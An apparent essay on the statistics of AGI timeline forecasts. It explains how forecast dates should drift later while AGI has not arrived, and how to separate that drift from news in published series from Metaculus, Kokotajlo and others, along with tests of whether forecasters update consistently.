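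A crowd's later move towards someone's forecast doesn't prove that the forecast was better than the crowd's, either. Lewis imagines ten events. A well-calibrated crowd gives each a 90% chance, and one person gives each 99%. Nine of the events happen, so the crowd moves towards the bolder forecast nine times out of ten. The bolder forecaster still scores worse overall, because the one miss outweighs the nine small gains.

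Frequent reversals are not a sign of good forecasting either. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a consistent forecaster at 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and then at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. Ten such round trips in a row therefore have at most about a 0.5% chance. By the same calculation, Greenblatt's single fall from 25% to 15% and return to 26% had up to about a 50% chance, so it isn't suspicious.

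### When people disagree about whether AGI has arrived

Everything so far assumes that people will know when AGI arrives. If the threshold is vague, they may not, and then they have only partial evidence that it hasn't arrived.

Suppose that if the event had already happened, there would be a chance d that people would have recognised it by now. If nobody has recognised it, the rescaling formula still works with one change. The elapsed probability p becomes d × p:

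new probability of arrival by t = (F(t) − dp) / (1 − dp).

In the ten-year example, p is 20% after two years. If people recognise only half of arrivals, the median moves to the middle of year 6 instead of the end, and there is an 11% chance that AGI has already arrived. A quiet year should move the forecast less when people recognise AGI less reliably. In practice, d would be lower for recent arrivals, so the last few months would count for less than earlier ones.

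The correction could be large for the most confident forecasters, such as anyone who shared the AI Futures Project's highest November estimate, a 65% chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028. The table shows what their forecast should be in January 2028 if nobody has recognised an arrival and nothing else relevant has happened.

| Share of arrivals that people recognise | New median, as a percentile of the old forecast | Chance that it has already arrived |
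|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82.5th | 0% |
| 90% | 79th | 16% |
| 50% | 66th | 48% |

People would probably notice an AI that outperformed every expert, at least after its developer released it. Other milestones are harder to observe. The software-engineering milestone, for example, depends on whether a company would prefer its human engineers or its AI if it had to choose, and companies are unlikely to face that choice.

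Even the measurements that lead up to the milestone are uncertain. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found AI made engineers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, which METR thought was too low, and an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff whose answers averaged four times as fast. Using Kokotajlo's other estimates, the milestone is 33 months away if the current speedup is 1.2 and 13 months away if it is four. That 20-month gap comes entirely from disagreement about the current speedup, and it is far larger than any no-news drift over a quarter or a year.

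Small differences in definition also matter. In the 2026 post, Redwood Research gives a 30% chance that, by the end of 2028, a company would be better off losing its human AI researchers than its recent AI. It gives about 26% to a stricter version, in which losing the humans would slow research by only about 5%. Greenblatt's earlier forecasts used the stricter version, so a reader who compared them with the 30% would overestimate the shortening by about four points. In August 2025, drift changed his 2029 figure by only 1.5 points in total.

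A change in who answers can also look like drift. Suppose a survey averages the forecasts of two people. One expects AGI in 2027 under an easy definition, and the other expects it in 2033 under a hard one, so the average is 2030. If the first person decides in 2027 that AGI has arrived and stops answering, the survey's average jumps to 2033, although neither person has changed their mind.

A year without AGI can also be uninformative when a forecast is conditional. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates were for the real world or for a world in which AI developed as fast as technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had been assuming the second meaning, which the project has now adopted. If governments or companies then slow AI down on purpose, a year without AGI will be only weak evidence about when it would have arrived at full speed, and forecasters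 should not rescale those dates as they would after a year of full-speed development.

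## Subtracting the drift from a published series

A new AGI date differs from the previous one partly because time has passed and partly because the forecaster has learned or reconsidered something. Rolling the old forecast forward separates the two:

news component = date the forecaster gives now − date the old forecast would give now with no other news.

A negative result means that something other than waiting moved the date earlier. For a whole series, the steps are:

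1. Choose one event and one statistic, and set aside any entries that use others.
2. Write down every percentile and deadline probability the forecaster published, with the date of publication.
3. Rescale each forecast to the date of the next one and read off the chosen statistic. If the forecaster published only a median, do this for several hazard shapes.
4. Subtract, repeat for the next pair of forecasts, and report the range across the shapes.

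A mistake at the first step can easily be larger than the drift. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. Someone who treated these as forecasts of the same milestone would mistake the 69-year difference for a response to news. The answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which it would reach a given probability, so both the milestone and the form of the question have to stay the same.

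The subtraction is often easy when the definition stays fixed. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the "every task" median moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Under a constant hazard, the median would be expected to move about one year later without news, so the news moved it about 14 years earlier.

### From fifty years to five on Metaculus

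The best-known series comes from Metaculus. A chart in the 80,000 Hours review shows the expected wait for AGI falling from 50 years to five over four years, though people often say the drop took five years.

Each number is the wait from the year of the forecast. Fifty years from 2020 is 2070, and five years from 2025 is 2030, so the forecast arrival date moved about 40 years earlier. The wait fell by 45 years because five years also passed between the two forecasts.

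With a constant hazard, the 2020 forecast would have slipped to 2075 by 2025, so the news component is 45 years. This equals the fall in the wait, because a constant hazard leaves the wait unchanged when there is no news. Someone who assumes a constant hazard can therefore read a chart of "years until AGI" as a chart of news, with the drift already removed. Other shapes give different answers:

| Shape of the 2020 forecast, median 2070 | Elapsed probability by 2025 | Drift | News component |
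|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 15 years | 0.1% | under two weeks | 40 years earlier |
| Weibull, shape 2 | 0.7% | 3 months | 40 years earlier |
| Lognormal, sigma 1 | 1.1% | 8 months | 41 years earlier |
| Uniform over 100 years | 5% | 2.5 years | 42.5 years earlier |
| Exponential | 6.7% | 5 years | 45 years earlier |
| Unknown constant hazard, gamma shape 1 | 9.1% | 10 years | 50 years earlier |

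The hazard shape matters much less here than the starting figure, which is hard to confirm. The 80,000 Hours review labels it a mean in the chart's caption but a median in the text. A similar chart, ARK Invest's *AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated* (2024), passes through 80, 50, 34, 18 and 8 years. It describes the benchmark in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), but it includes an average for the period before GPT-3. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and Metaculus did not open that question until 23 August, so the earliest part of the chart must come from another source.

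Metaculus also has an easier question, about "weakly general" AI, opened in January 2020. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* defines the easier question as including a modest Turing test, school mathematics and an Atari game. The harder one includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, interview-level programming problems and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives a forecast of January 2026 for the easier question, about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. The early 2020 forecast was therefore about 2051, 31 years away, not 50.

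A median wait of 31 years and a mean of 50 could describe the same forecast. If the wait is lognormal with a sigma of 1, the mean is 1.65 times the median, so a median of 31 years implies a mean of 51. If the chart starts with a mean and ends with a median, it overstates the fall by about 20 years.

The starting month matters just as much. Metaculus users discussing the forecast in spring 2022, apparently for the easier question, noted that it had been 2032 in November 2020 and 2047 in October 2021, before falling back to 2036. By the time the forecast for that question reached January 2026, it had moved 25 years earlier since early 2020 but only six years earlier since November 2020. With a constant hazard, drift would add at most six years to either figure.

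The slip during 2021 is also far too large to be drift. With a constant hazard, the date would have moved by about a year in those eleven months, but it moved by fifteen years. Users who noticed this could only guess at the reason, such as the lack of a GPT-4 announcement. A series that moved fifteen years one way and eleven the other within about eighteen months is too volatile to support a figure as exact as 45. It does support the direction, since no hazard shape makes a median move earlier without news.

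### The Metaculus slip of 2025

Forecasts on the harder question over a shorter, more recent period are more useful. In early 2025, its forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. By February 2026, both dates had moved two years later, according to 80,000 Hours. Much of that shift was probably drift, although it looks like a clear loss of confidence.

If "2027" means the middle of 2027, the early forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI arriving in the first two and a half years. The 13 months that passed therefore held about 11% of the forecast's probability, so the new median should be roughly the old 55th percentile.

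The date that percentile corresponds to depends on how widely the forecasters had spread their probability after the median. When 1,499 people had answered the question, the median was April 2030 and the upper quartile was April 2038. When 1,741 had answered, Metaculus showed a median of July 2032 and an upper quartile of December 2041. The quarter of the probability just after the median therefore covered 8 to 9.5 years. If that probability is spread evenly over the period, the drift is 1.7 to 2 years. If it follows a lognormal curve, which puts more of it in the early years, the drift is a little over one year.

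Drift accounts for at least half of the two-year slip in the median, and perhaps all of it. The 25% date should have slipped by 12 to 15 months without news, which leaves most of a year unexplained. Both published dates are whole years, so rounding could account for that too. If the forecasters did become less confident, the reason may have had little to do with AI that does office work. 80,000 Hours points out that the definition of AGI requires robotics, which lags behind.

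### Kokotajlo's median since 2018

Kokotajlo's forecasts are easier to check because the AI Futures Project has published them with the original quotations. They also show how often the event being forecast changes within one person's series.

| Date of forecast | Median | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | human–machine intelligence parity |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | human-level machine intelligence |
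| November 2020 | 2030 | "the point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | "AI timelines" |
| December 2022 | 2027 | "timelines" |
| November 2023 | 2027 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs |
| February 2024 | 2027 | AGI |
| January 2025 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | AGI |
| November 2025 | 2030 | "timelines" |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
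| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | the same |

The 20-year drop during 2020 coincides with a change in the forecast event from AGI to a point of no return, which could come earlier. The Project also roughly estimated the first two medians from the 30% and later 40% probability that Kokotajlo gave to AGI arriving by 2040. Under a constant hazard, those probabilities imply medians of about 2061 and 2047, which shrinks the first drop from 20 years to 14.

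The probabilities of arrival by 2040 are safer to compare. Under that constant hazard, the 2018 forecast gave a little under 3% to arrival before early 2020. When AGI didn't arrive in that time, the 30% would have fallen to 28% without any news. News therefore raised his probability by 12 points, not the 10-point difference between the published figures.

The next table shows the December 2022 forecast rolled forward, using the same kinds of hazard shape as before. 2027 is taken as mid-2027, as in the Project's chart.

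| Shape of the December 2022 forecast | No-news median in January 2025 | No-news median in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 30% of the wait | mid-2027 | autumn 2027 |
| Weibull, shape 2 | end of 2027 | mid-2028 |
| Uniform | mid-2028 | early 2029 |
| Lognormal, sigma 1 | end of 2028 | early 2030 |
| Exponential | summer 2029 | summer 2030 |
| What Kokotajlo reported | 2027 | December 2030 |

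If his forecast would have drifted later by half a year to one year per year without news, then news must have moved it one to two years earlier for it to stay at 2027. That news need not have surprised him, since progress on trend can also bring a date earlier. Looking back on the period since early 2022, he wrote that things had "gone mostly as I expected".

The lower rate seems closer to his views. In December 2025, he gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026, and his hazard around the median date was nearly twice as high. That ratio implies a drift of a little over half a year per year. His 2022 forecast may have had a different shape, but he has long expected AI to speed up its own development, which makes the hazard rise. One year of hidden shortening is therefore a better guess than two.

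Rounding makes even that estimate uncertain. If his median was January 2027 at first and December 2027 two years later, it slipped by eleven months, about as much as a uniform forecast slips with no news. If it instead moved from December 2027 to January 2027, the news component is nearly a year larger than the table implies. In February 2024 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within about three years, which suggests a median of early 2027 at that date. The starting point is less clear, because in December 2022 he said only that his timelines had shortened. The 2027 figure for that date comes from later remarks, including one in February 2025 that his median had been there "since 2022".

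Following the four steps mechanically can also understate the drift when entries repeat, because refitting a lognormal curve hides drift. Fitting a new curve at each of the five dates when his median was 2027 gives a total drift of about nine months, while a single curve that starts in December 2022 gives 17 months. It is better to keep the old curve until the forecaster publishes new percentiles or moves the date.

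When a forecast keeps the same date for many years, the drift to subtract can be far more than a year or two. Since 2001, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given human-level AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to the AI Futures Project. Without news, a normal forecast like the one in the table would have slipped to about 2032 by the end of 2025, a uniform one to about 2041 and an exponential one to 2053. Keeping 2028 was therefore a strong claim about how well AI had progressed over those 24 years, unless Legg was very sure of the date from the start or had not recalculated it.

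### How much of the later slip was bad news

During 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to December 2030, a delay of about three and a half years. Drift accounts for six months to a year of that, so news accounts for the remaining two and a half to three years.

The news looks much less bad when measured from December 2022. With a constant hazard and no news, his forecast would have reached summer 2030 by January 2026, within five months of the date he gave. With a uniform forecast, the net effect of the news was to move the date about two years later. In either case, some of what looked like a retreat in 2025 reversed an earlier shortening, which had been hidden because his forecast stayed at 2027 instead of drifting later.

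Only part of the remainder came from watching AI. In December 2025, the group rebuilt its forecasting model, which moved the median for full coding automation three to five years later. Kokotajlo mostly followed the new model over his intuition, which still favoured an earlier date. The AI Futures Project judged that the better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. Its breakdown of a five-year difference, using Lifland's settings, shows why:

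| Source of the change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI before it can fully automate coding | about 2 years later |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year later |
| Revised parameters, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year later |

The first row includes the effect of a bug that made the old model exaggerate how much AI would help in the meantime. In the last row, 0.6 years came from AI's 80%-reliability time horizon growing more slowly than the old settings implied. The breakdown clearly ties only that part of the five years to observed progress. The milestone and settings differ from those behind Kokotajlo's AGI median, so the proportions do not carry over exactly. But they show that a news component can consist mainly of corrected reasoning. A forecaster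 could have found and fixed the bug even in a year when AI progressed exactly as expected.

The 2026 revisions need less correction for drift because they came quickly. Between January and April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians for AI that matches top experts about a year and a half earlier. At Kokotajlo's rate, three months without news would move a forecast about seven weeks later, so the news component is slightly more than a year and a half. It again combined several things, including new models that continued the fast trend, a new version of METR's time-horizon measure, and Kokotajlo's lower estimate of the time horizon that automated coding requires, which fell from three years to one.

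By November the correction was smaller still. In August, Lifland and colleagues had put Kokotajlo's median for the coding milestone only 15 months away. With no news, the median of a lognormal curve fitted to his percentiles would have drifted later by less than two weeks before the group's next revision.

### Changes in the crowd

Crowd forecasts have problems that a single person's record does not, because people enter a forecast and then forget to update it. In a quiet year, these stale forecasts keep the crowd's date fixed when a consistent forecaster's date would move later, so subtracting the expected drift makes it seem that news had shortened the forecast. After real news, stale forecasts spread a single revision over many months, which makes one piece of news seem like several.

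*Is Metaculus Slow to Update* quotes an example of the second effect from the writer Scott Alexander. Suppose many people give an event an 80% chance, then news arrives that should lower it to 10%. If nobody revises their old forecast, and a few newcomers arrive each day and say 10%, the average falls every day. Metaculus uses a somewhat better method, and the post found that the slight momentum on its busiest questions had vanished after two days. That is reassuring for ordinary questions, but forecasters have less reason to revisit a question that may not resolve for a decade.

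One sign of a stale forecast is probability on dates that have already passed. With 1,554 forecasters, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* still had 0.4% on arrival before late March 2020, although its median was December 2026. Later, with 1,663 forecasters, it had 0.1%. Amounts this small are harmless, but if a crowd forecast still had 10% on past dates, the median of what remained would be the forecast's 55th percentile, and one would need to rescale the forecast before comparing it with anything.

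New forecasters can move the date even if nobody changes their mind. Around the time the Metaculus date fell by six years in spring 2022, the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in a month. Suppose every original forecaster kept their old date and all 70 newcomers chose earlier ones. In a simple median of individual dates, the new median would be the original group's 38th percentile. That could plausibly be six years before their old median, so the newcomers could account for the whole fall. They may have been right, and new AI papers may even have prompted them to join, but the fall shouldn't be described as 284 people changing their minds.

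### Changes in the question

The roboticist Hans Moravec's forecasts show how a change of definition can make a neutral revision look like bad news. According to the AI Futures Project, in 1988 he expected human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers. In 1999 he gave 2040. Measured from the 2010 forecast, the date had slipped 30 years in eleven, far more than a constant hazard would produce, but measured from the 2030 forecast it had slipped only ten, which requires no bad news. Neither calculation is reliable unless his dates were medians, but the choice of starting date affects the result far more than the choice of hazard.

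Converting one event into another by adding a fixed number of years does not solve this. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* reports medians for the easier and harder questions that were 57 months apart, but a separate question about the wait between weak AGI and superintelligence gave about 26 months. Different people may have answered the questions, and some may have forgotten to update their answers. But even a single consistent group could produce such a mismatch, because the median of a difference is generally not the difference between two medians. Lifland calculated his April 2025 AGI median by adding a year to his 2030 median for a superhuman coder. If he later changed his estimate of that gap, the series would show an AGI revision even if his coding forecast had not moved.

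Adding or dropping a condition has a similar effect. Suppose Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast had included a 10% chance of a deliberate slowdown that would delay AGI until after 2037. If he then began to forecast only worlds without a slowdown, his new median would be the date by which the old forecast gave AGI a 45% chance of arriving, about five months before the old median of December 2030. That shift is three times the drift he would expect over a quarter, and it would require no news. Lifland and colleagues adopted such a condition in August 2026, so the dates they gave before and after are not strictly comparable.

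### When the forecaster misremembers

All of this assumes that the old forecast is on record, but Greenblatt reconstructed his starting point for 2025 later. In August 2025, Redwood Research wrote that at the beginning of the year, his median for AI that can fully automate AI research was about the start of 2033. In another note, he put the same median at about January 2032, and said he had partly worked the number out backwards and might not have quoted it at the time.

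Both accounts put his newer median around January 2034. Using the earlier, generous estimate of 2% elapsed probability, drift explains about two months of the change. News then explains about ten months if he started from 2033, or 22 months if he started from 2032. That 12-month difference is as large as a full year's drift under a constant hazard, and it comes from one forecaster's memory of his own view earlier the same year.

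## Testing whether the remaining shortening is surprising

Subtracting the drift from each revision leaves its news component. If most of these components are negative, something other than waiting keeps moving the date earlier. A consistent forecaster will sometimes produce such a run by chance, and a statistical test measures how likely that is.

A test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption it tries to reject. People who test forecasts usually assume that revisions average zero. But a published series continues only while AGI has not arrived, so the null should be

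expected revision = average drift given non-arrival.

When a forecast has a long late tail, the median's expected drift is usually larger than its no-news drift, so a test that uses the no-news figure will understate how surprising a run of shortenings is.

### Six invented revisions

Suppose a forecaster revises a date once a year for six years. The date moves one year earlier, two later, four earlier, not at all, one earlier and two earlier. The revisions average one year earlier, with a standard deviation of two years. The usual test statistic is

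t = (average revision − expected drift) / (standard deviation / √6).

| Expected drift, in years per year | t-statistic | Chance of a t-statistic this low or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.22 | 14% |
| 0.5, as in the ten-year example | −1.84 | 6% |
| 1, as under a constant hazard | −2.45 | 3% |

By the common 5% standard, the series is surprising if the forecast should have drifted later by more than about 0.65 years per year. It is therefore surprising if the drift should have been one year per year, but not if it should have been zero.

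These percentages are not the chance that the forecaster was consistent. Estimating that requires an alternative explanation to compare with the null. Suppose yearly revisions follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is known to be two years. The probability of the six revisions is then proportional to

exp(−6 × (average revision − expected drift)² / (2 × 2²)).

Raising the drift from 0 to 0.5 makes the data 2.6 times less probable under the null, and raising it from 0 to 1 makes them 9.5 times less probable. If an alternative has a fixed expected revision, the probability of the data under it doesn't depend on the drift, so the evidence against the null grows by the same factors for any such alternative.

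For example, the alternative might be a slow forecaster whose date moves one year earlier each year on average. The data favour that alternative by about 2 to 1 with no drift, 5 to 1 with a drift of 0.5 and 20 to 1 with a drift of 1. Someone who began at even odds would become 68%, 84% or 95% confident that the forecaster was slow. These ratios are generous to the alternative because it predicts exactly the average that occurred.

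The gain is smaller if the alternative is defined relative to the drift, because a slow forecaster's date should also move later as years pass without AGI. If "slow" means that the date moves one year earlier than a consistent forecaster's would, the odds are about 2, 4.5 and 9.5 to 1, and the evidence grows by factors of only 2.1 and 4.5.

The correction also reduces the number of years of forecasts needed to detect a problem. If a forecaster's date really moves one year earlier each year on average, with the same known spread, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 25 years to have an 80% chance of rejecting a drift of zero. It needs 11 years if the correct drift is half a year later per year, and seven if it is one year later per year.

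### Six shortenings in a row

Many people count only how often a forecast date moved earlier. If each yearly revision is equally likely to move the date earlier or later, six shortenings in a row have a 1.6% chance. The expected drift later makes each shortening less likely, but skew in the news can make it more likely.

| Chance of shortening in a given year | Chance of six in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
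| 35%, lowered by drift | 0.2% |
| 60%, raised by skew | 4.7% |

If revisions are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of two years, a drift of about nine months later gives the 35% chance of shortening each year. A 60% chance is also compatible with drift, because a date with a 60% chance of moving one year earlier and a 40% chance of moving 2.75 years later moves half a year later on average. Replacing the coin flip with a better model can therefore make six shortenings in a row nearly nine times less likely or three times more likely. For a median, a 60% chance six years running is probably too high, because skew cannot keep moving a consistent median earlier indefinitely.

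These figures apply to one forecaster and six years chosen in advance. If each year's revision is a fair coin flip, a ten-year record has a 4.7% chance of containing a run of six shortenings. Among 20 independent forecasters with six-year records, the chance that at least one shortened every time is 27%. People tend to discuss whichever forecaster has the most striking record, so they should allow for the others they passed over.

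### Events that did not happen in the sample

Skew can make shortening far more likely than 60%. Suppose a forecast date has a 98% chance each year of moving one year earlier and a 2% chance of moving 49 years later, perhaps because governments might ban AGI. The expected revision is zero, but the chance of six shortenings in a row is 89%. The t-test fails here because it estimates the spread from the six revisions, which probably don't include the rare large one.

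Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove the general version. For any series of expected values, one can construct a consistent forecaster who was almost certain to produce it. Rejecting a series of mean dates as inconsistent therefore requires an assumption about how large the revisions could have been. The forecaster's own distribution can supply one, because the sum of squared revisions should equal, on average, the fall in the variance of the forecast. Lifland's August forecast for the software-engineering milestone had a very long late tail, so large later moves were possible. Kokotajlo's tail was much shorter, so this explanation is much weaker for his forecast.

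Economists call this a peso problem. Webb (1987), in *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, gives the example of Russian investors in 1916. If they thought a Bolshevik revolution was possible, they would reasonably have paid less for shares, and until one happened, share prices would have looked too low for the companies' earnings.

AGI forecasts have two such problems that bias the record in opposite directions. Because AGI has not arrived, the record lacks the large shifts toward earlier dates that would have balanced the drift. It may also lack large shifts toward later dates, because there has been no ban or long plateau. The drift correction accounts only for the first problem.

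Looking only at cases where AGI has not arrived also affects how often we should expect earlier news to have been good. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely this year. After good news, AGI has a 40% chance of arriving next year, and after bad news it has none. Out of 100 such cases, AGI arrives next year in 20. Of the remaining 80, only 30 had good news this year. At the end of next year, an observer should therefore expect 37.5% of the cases without AGI to have had good news, although the chance of good news was 50% beforehand.

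Adding up one-year drifts misses this, because each accounts for AGI not arriving only up to the end of its own year. Calculating a single drift from the first forecast to the end of the whole period includes it. The difference is small for most records that end in 2026, since few forecasters gave much probability to AGI arriving in those years. It would be much larger for the bullish forecasts of November 2026 if AGI had still not arrived in 2029.

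### Whether revisions predict one another

A forecaster's revisions can average the right amount and still be predictable. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) tested whether each revision was uncorrelated with the forecaster's previous ones, as it should be if the forecaster used all the information in past forecasts. In 51 tests of forecasts for the economy, energy use and oil prices, the correlation was positive 50 times, meaning that an upward revision tended to follow another.

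*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) points to a likely reason. It examined about 1,200 adjustments by four major forecasters and the consensus between 1978 and 1982, and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly and seemed averse to large, rapid changes. An AGI forecaster with the same habit would turn one piece of good news into several shortenings.

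Non-arrival can produce a positive correlation between successive revisions without slow updating. If every revision contains a drift of one year and the standard deviation is two years, a calculation that assumes revisions average zero will find a correlation of about 0.2. Subtracting each year's own drift fixes this, but subtracting the average drift may not. In the ten-year lognormal forecast, the drift grows in each of the first five quiet years. Subtracting the average from all five leaves low values followed by high ones, which have a correlation of about 0.3 even though there was no news.

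Slow updating would make successive revisions positively correlated. In the invented series, their correlation is −0.6 when measured around their own average, even though the average revision looks surprising compared with a drift of one year. But with six revisions, a correlation would have to be around 0.8 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, and detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take more than 40 yearly revisions.

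### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin test probabilities instead of dates. If Q is the probability of AGI by a fixed deadline, its uncertainty is Q × (1 − Q), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in Q. They prove that a consistent forecaster's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, become more certain.

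The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision from Q to Q′,

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2Q − 1) × (Q − Q′).

The right-hand side averages zero because Q is already known and the expected value of Q′ is Q. The difference is positive when a probability tends to move back towards 50% and negative when it tends to move away. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, beliefs show too much movement when people overreact to evidence and too little when they underreact.

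The equality between movement and uncertainty reduction depends on including the worlds in which AGI arrives. Suppose AGI doesn't arrive, and the probability of arrival by a deadline falls by two points a year, from 20% to zero at the deadline ten years later. The movement is then 10 × 0.02², or 0.004, while the uncertainty falls by 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

| Outcome | Chance | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
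|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives before the deadline | 20% | about 0.80 on average | 0.16 |
| AGI does not arrive | 80% | almost 0 | 0.16 |
| Weighted average | | about 0.16 | 0.16 |

Anyone who sees only the second row will conclude that the forecaster hardly reacted to the information they received, because their revisions reflected only a fortieth of it. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the same mistake with a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe makes an observer slightly more confident that he will win. If he does win, a standard test of the observer's forecasts can wrongly reject their consistency with arbitrarily high confidence. Augenblick and Rabin also prove that very low movement in a single series of forecasts is never enough to show that a forecaster is inconsistent.

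The bias reverses above 50%. A probability that slides smoothly from 80% to 50% because AGI has not arrived has almost no movement, but its uncertainty rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The test result is 0.09 too much movement, which looks like overreaction. A forecaster who starts at 80% and updates correctly could therefore seem to overreact in the first half of a quiet decade and underreact in the second.

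The correction follows from the same algebra. If AGI does not arrive,

expected (movement − uncertainty reduction) = (2Q − 1) × expected fall in Q.

If a 20% probability should fall by two points, the expected difference is −0.012, so the test should compare the observed difference with −0.012 instead of zero.

Greenblatt's forecasts for the automation of AI research by the start of 2029 show how little movement real AGI forecast series contain. They went from 25% to 15% and back to 26%, a movement of 0.022, while the uncertainty rose by 0.005. Under one of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas, a consistent forecaster who starts at 25% has at most a 5% chance of accumulating more than about 2.35 of movement before the question resolves. Greenblatt could have made the same round trip a hundred times without exceeding that limit. The formula is very cautious because it assumes the worst case, but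 even half the limit would be far above Greenblatt's total.

### Comparing whole distributions

A single date or deadline probability leaves out most of a forecast. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, introduce a test for a series of complete distributions. For each pair of successive forecasts, the tester draws a random date from the newer one and finds its percentile in the older one. A consistent forecaster's old distribution is the average of the possible new ones, so a draw from the new forecast should look like a draw from the old. Over many pairs, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 and be independent of each other.

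This test can find faults that don't show up in the average revision. In one example, a forecaster adds up a series of random changes and correctly updates the mean after each one, but believes the changes have four times their real variance. The mean's revisions average zero and are uncorrelated, so they pass Nordhaus's test, but the percentiles fail this one because the distributions are too wide. In another example, the forecaster moves only halfway from the last forecast towards the best new one, and the percentiles become partly predictable from past news.

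Non-arrival removes the lowest percentiles. After the first quiet year of the ten-year example, every draw from the new forecast falls between the 10th and 100th percentiles of the old one, with an average of 55. The lowest tenth is missing because it covers the cases in which the event happened that year. Rescaling the old forecast in the usual way before looking up the percentile corrects for this.

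Suppose that, after the same quiet year, the forecaster instead decides that the event is certain to happen by the end of year 6 and equally likely at any moment before then. Draws from the new forecast fall, on average, at the 35th percentile of the old one, or the 28th after the correction. After six revisions of that relative size, the average percentile would typically be 1.3 standard errors below 50 without the correction and 1.9 below with it.

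The correction works even when the forecaster has learned other things, and for medians as well as means, because it applies to the whole distribution. Wilkinson and Ferro also point out that one can test whether the forecasts are coherent with each other without using the outcome, which suits an event that has not happened. A forecaster with coherent but badly mistaken views about AI could pass this test. Few AGI forecasters publish more than three percentiles, so the tester usually has to assume the rest of the curve, and that choice can move a date by years, as it did with Lifland's forecast.

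### One event and many forecasters

These tests all work best with many resolved events. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who gave each piece of evidence slightly too little weight. With 100 resolved series, the movement test detected the error 63% of the time, and a test of correlation between successive revisions detected it 14% of the time. With ten series, the figures fell to 13% and 8%, barely above the false-alarm rate. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the movement test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 19 resolved questions that each started at 20%.

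The average revision is more useful for detecting a different fault, a wrong starting probability. When the simulated people updated correctly but began at 60% instead of 50%, a test of the average revision detected the error in 52% of samples of 100 series, compared with 6% for the movement test. If a forecaster's only mistake was to start with AGI too far away, that mistake is therefore most likely to show up in the average revision, which is also the statistic that most needs the drift correction.

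Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, considered pooling forecasts of different events to get more data. AGI offers only one event, and adding more forecasters hardly helps because they react to the same news. If 20 forecasters' revisions have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, their average contains about as much information as

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) = 1.2

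independent forecasters. Treating them as 20 separate cases would make the t-statistic about four times too large. When everyone who revised their date in early 2026 moved it earlier, that was closer to one observation than to several.

A crowd's median forecast can also behave differently from its members' forecasts. *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* reports that individual forecasters of inflation overreacted to their own revisions, while the average forecast underreacted. This can happen when people notice the same news at different times. A median arrival date that keeps moving earlier therefore doesn't show that the individual forecasters are slow to update.

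### Noise and the choice of hazard

People do not report their beliefs exactly. Someone whose view has not changed might give 20% one month and 25% the next. If the reporting error has a standard deviation of five percentage points, it adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to the expected excess movement of each revision. That is more than all the movement in the ten-year slide from 20% to zero. Noise can therefore make a consistent forecaster look overreactive, and can hide the apparent underreaction caused by non-arrival.

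Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, when they measured the beliefs of language models choosing experiments. Without a correction for noise, even a perfectly rational agent would have appeared to overreact. The models still overreacted after the correction. AGI forecasts have no separate measure of noise, although asking forecasters the same question twice within a few days would provide one.

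Noise has the opposite effect on Nordhaus's test. If a reported date is too early by chance, the timeline shortens and then lengthens again when the error disappears. This makes successive revisions look negatively correlated and can hide slow updating. Rounding the median to a whole year has the same effect. This hardly matters when the date moves by two years at a time, but if quarterly revisions are typically half a year, rounding alone can produce a correlation of around −0.2.

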